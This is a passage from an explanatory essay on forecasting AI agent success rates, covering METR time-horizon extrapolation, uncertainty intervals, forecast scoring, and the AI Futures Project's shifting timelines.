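METR's logistic curve gives some reason to expect a straight line. On that curve, the log-odds of success on a task of length t are β × ln(h/t), where h is the 50% time horizon and β the slope. If the horizon doubles every D months, the log-odds rise by β × ln 2 / D each month. GPT-5's slope of 0.81 and a doubling time of 3.6 months give a rise of 0.156 a month, close to the 0.150 from OpenAI's figures. The match is partly luck, because OpenAI's tasks and time estimates differ from METR's.

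In OpenAI's results, success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%, a gain of 0.183 in log-odds a month. At that rate, it would reach 99% after 28 months, four months before success on the shorter tasks. The two lines cross after about 14 months, after which agents would do better on the longer tasks. Longer tasks are unlikely to become easier than shorter ones, so at least one of the slopes is probably wrong. Using the average of the two slopes for the shorter tasks would bring their 99% date forward by three months.

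### Widening the second forecast

The rates come from a limited number of tasks. If OpenAI judged 200 tasks for each rate, sampling error alone would give an 80% interval of 24 to 43 months for the wait until 99%. With 2,000 tasks for each rate, the interval would be 29 to 35 months.

Researchers may also have changed which tasks they gave to agents, as EconoTimes notes. If 30% of the gain in log-odds came from choosing more suitable tasks, and that part of the gain could not be repeated, the wait would be about 1.4 times as long. If researchers instead gave agents harder tasks, the wait could be shorter by a similar factor.

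The pace of progress may also change, and past forecasts give a rough idea of how much. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress during 2025. The last column below divides the actual gain in log-odds by the median forecast gain.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Actual gain ÷ forecast gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.5 |
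| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.9 |

Progress ranged from about half as fast as the median forecast to about twice as fast. The first ratio would be 0.7 if forecasters had started from an earlier score of 55%, as some did. Four benchmarks are a very small sample, but they support allowing for progress to differ from the forecast by a factor of two in either direction.

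To combine the three sources of uncertainty, the forecaster takes the logarithm of each factor, squares the logarithms, adds them and takes the square root of the sum. This assumes the errors are independent.

| Source of uncertainty | Factor either way | 80% interval for the wait until 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance, with 200 tasks per rate | 1.34 | 24 to 43 months |
| Choice of tasks | 1.4 | 23 to 45 months |
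| Pace of progress | 2 | 16 to 64 months |
| All three | 2.3 | 14 to 73 months |

The combined interval runs from December 2027 to November 2032, almost five years, even though it starts from two real measurements.

This still assumes that agents can reach 99%, which they can't if more than 1% of the tasks are impossible as stated. The wide gap in success between kinds of work also suggests that some tasks may keep the average down for a long time. Two readings are too few to show whether success will level off below 99%. A curve that levels off at 90% fits both readings exactly and gives 79% a year later, compared with 84% for the straight line.

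If the forecaster gives a 30% chance to a ceiling below 99%, the overall 10% date is February 2028 and the 50% date is August 2030. There is again no 90% date.

This forecast can include a reference class as before, but a measured trend deserves more of the weight. If there is no ceiling, giving the NASA delays a quarter of the weight moves the median by only four months. It moves the 90% date by about two and a half years, from late 2032 to early 2035. The reference class therefore mostly affects the late end of the forecast.

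Progress could also speed up steadily as AI does more AI research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is twice the fastest rate of progress it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that people are reacting too quickly to this evidence, because more computing power for experiments probably explains some of the acceleration.

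If the monthly gain in log-odds doubled every year, agents would reach 99% after 18 months instead of 32. If it halved every year, they would level off at about 92%. The forecast allows for both, since 18 months falls within its interval and it includes the chance of a ceiling.

### What a third reading would do

Suppose OpenAI repeats the measurement in May 2027, seven months after the last one. The straight line predicts 71%. The forecaster can then fit a new line to all three readings by least squares. Because the readings are equally spaced, the new line's slope is the last log-odds minus the first, divided by 14 months.

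| Success rate in May 2027 | Gain in log-odds per month | Date the new line reaches 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.115 | May 2030 |
| 71% | 0.150 | June 2029 |
| 80% | 0.185 | November 2028 |

The third reading would halve the sampling error in the slope, because the measurements would span twice as much time. It would also be the first test of whether the line is straight, since a line always fits two points. A reading of 60% would mean the second seven months had brought only about half the gain of the first seven, and the forecaster should then assign a ceiling more than a 30% chance.

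Waiting to see agents pass 99% would be a slow way to find out. Bova (2025), in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, simulated evaluators tracking AI risks on a limited budget and found that they can detect new capabilities substantially late. Bova recommends METR's method of fitting a logistic curve, which reduces the lag.

### Scoring an interval

The simplest test of a set of intervals is *coverage*, the share that contain the true value. If only twelve of a forecaster's twenty 80% intervals contain it, the forecaster is probably overconfident, because a well-calibrated forecaster would get twelve or fewer only about 3% of the time. The 3% figure assumes the forecasts are independent, but twenty forecasts about AI that all depend on one trend may succeed or fail together.

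A forecaster could get perfect coverage without knowing anything by making four intervals out of five enormously wide and the fifth absurdly narrow. The *interval score* discourages this by charging for width as well as for misses. For an interval from l to u that should contain the truth with probability 1 − α, the score is

(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from the truth to the nearest end, if the truth is outside)

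Lower scores are better. For an 80% interval, α is 0.2, so each month by which the outcome falls outside the interval adds as much to the score as ten months of width. On average, forecasters get their best scores by giving the 10% and 90% dates they actually believe.

Suppose one forecaster uses the interval above, December 2027 to November 2032, which is 59 months wide. Another gives January to December 2029, which is 11 months wide. If agents reach 99% in June 2029, the first forecaster scores 59 and the second 11. If they reach it in December 2030, the first still scores 59, but the second scores 11 + 10 × 12 = 131. The narrow interval therefore suits only a forecaster with good reason to be that confident.

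The score cannot be final until the event happens, which is a problem when the forecast allows that it may never happen. Forecasters can instead score the probability they gave for the event happening by a fixed date. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if not). The bedroom forecast gave a 44% chance that robots would pass the test by May 2031, so it will score 0.31 if they do and 0.19 if they do not.

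### The record on AI progress

In the 2025 survey, four of the five benchmark results were above the median forecast, though two of them only slightly. On RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research tasks, the result of 1.13 was very close to the median forecast of 1.1. Forecasters tended to guess too low, but the published medians cannot show whether their individual intervals were too narrow.

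Effects outside the laboratory were harder to predict. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual total was $30.4 billion. An outdated starting figure explains part of the shortfall, but Epoch AI calculates that even a threefold rise from the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

Forecasters also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did. They overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did. Most respondents expected powerful AI soon, so general scepticism about AI is unlikely to explain why they underestimated revenue.

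In January, Cotra, who came third in that survey, forecast a median time horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours and an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. The best model then had a horizon of about five hours and was less than two months old, so the range corresponds to doubling times between roughly four and eight months.

Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours in February. METR's suite has 19 software tasks that take people more than eight hours. The model solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four of those reliably. In March Cotra raised the year-end guess to more than 100 hours.

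METR's November measurements put GPT-6 Astra at about 40 hours, already at the top of the January range. Doubling every 3.6 months from the original five hours would give about 60 hours by the end of December. The January range was therefore probably too low, and the March guess may have overcorrected. METR may not be able to settle this, because the human times that ErnestScribbler estimated are uncertain. Cotra's range was a 60% interval, which should miss two times in five, so a single miss is weak evidence of overconfidence.

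### The AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, has published its assumptions in unusual detail. These assumptions show how much a forecast date can depend on the required success rate.

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when a leading company would have a *superhuman coder*, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. They required an 80% success rate, a figure they called highly uncertain. They thought an AI with the same mix of strengths and weaknesses as human researchers would need somewhat less than 50%, while current systems, which are much more uneven, might need over 90%. Because they expected a superhuman coder to be less uneven than current systems, they chose 80%, which also let them use METR's published 80% horizons.

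For the required task length, Jurkovic's median was 1.5 months of work and Lifland's was ten years, measured on METR's scale. Starting from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025, Jurkovic's requirement is about 10 doublings away and Lifland's about 16. At their median doubling time of 4.5 months, those would take 45 and 73 months. But Jurkovic also gave a 40% chance, and Lifland a 45% chance, that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. In that case, the waits would shrink to 29 and 37 months, and any horizon, however long, would be reached within 45 months.

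Going by GPT-5's success curve, requiring 99% success instead of 80% would add five to six doublings. At a constant 4.5 months per doubling, this would add about 26 months to Jurkovic's date. If the doublings keep getting faster, it would add only about seven months. Someone who expects accelerating progress can therefore be much less precise about the reliability a task needs.

Their full forecasts also allowed for factors outside the models. Lifland's median was 2030, with an 80% interval from 2026 to after 2050, and Jurkovic's was 2028, with an interval from 2026 to 2040. Both intervals are very wide. A month later, Lifland still had to move the median of the time-horizon model from 2027 to 2029 after feedback on how it worked.

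By August 2026 the project preferred to estimate how much AI speeds up a company's programmers and extrapolate that, partly because nobody knew what time horizon would be long enough. This method doesn't require choosing a success rate, since unreliable agents save less time, but its estimates depend heavily on what programmers say about their own productivity.

The project's dates have moved in both directions, and its milestones have changed too.

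| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Medians of 2028 (Jurkovic) and 2030 (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | A company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than give up AI for coding | Daniel Kokotajlo's median moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | A company would sooner lose all its human researchers than its AI ones | Kokotajlo gives 50% before 2029 |
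| November 2026 | The same | All the authors think it likely during 2027 |

The April 2026 change comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The latest dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

The November change followed METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this assessment to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of that large a speedup by November below 4%.

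Lifland and colleagues updated the model by keeping only the simulated futures that matched the new estimate, which put the median for a superhuman AI researcher in February 2027. When they also required the futures to match a smaller acceleration of 1.2 times in May, the median moved later. Filtering works well when the model is sound and only its inputs are uncertain. But if the evidence lies in the most extreme 4% of a model's predictions, the model may be wrong, and the few futures that remain may be a poor guide. They looked for such faults but reached no firm conclusion, and their simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

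The original scenario had erred in the opposite direction. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. Naam considers the error far larger, because the scenario's 80% horizons were 111 times as long as the one he estimated for work inside OpenAI. Lifland and Kokotajlo mostly tracked published measures of progress, while Naam compared a forecast of benchmark horizons with success at ordinary research work.

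The ranges in recent forecasts of AI capability have therefore probably been too narrow, and in 2026 the forecasts mainly underestimated the speed of progress. The same acceleration probably caused both Cotra's miss and the project's, so together they are weaker evidence for this than two independent misses would be.
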